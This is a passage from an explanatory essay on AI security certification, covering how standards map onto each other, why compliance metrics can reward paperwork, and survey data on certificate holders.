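A widely accepted standard can reduce this work. In Pye Tait's survey, 48% of certificate holders said they saved time on security checks when a potential supplier had Cyber Essentials, and 76% said their own certificate made it easier to satisfy customers. Published mappings also help, because once one organisation has matched the requirements of two documents, others don't have to. Two newer AI standards, AIUC-1 and STAR for AI, already come with mappings to ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

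A mapping shows only that two provisions deal with the same subject. If it links a specific test for hallucinations to ISO/IEC 42001's general control on verification, a company that meets the general control may never have run the test. Mappings also need updating when laws change. Colorado's original AI law recognised ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced it in 2026.

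### Does compliance reward paperwork?

An article from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, argues that companies measure the wrong things. They count the policies they have introduced and the vulnerabilities they have closed, while their use of AI exposes them to new attacks. A company can improve both numbers without knowing that its staff have started using an AI tool on their own.

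The best reply is that security is very hard to measure directly. In *On AI Security*, Schneier recommends a report describing how software security changed over 30 years. Specialists began by trying to break into finished programs, then also examined the code and design, and eventually turned to standards for the development process. Tests can miss flaws, so it makes sense to check how a company works as well.

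Pye Tait also found that 76% of certificate holders had taken security measures beyond the required ones. This suggests that most don't treat certification as just paperwork, although careful firms might have taken those measures without it.

Some paperwork is also useful in itself, as the shop's logs were after the false kettle recall.
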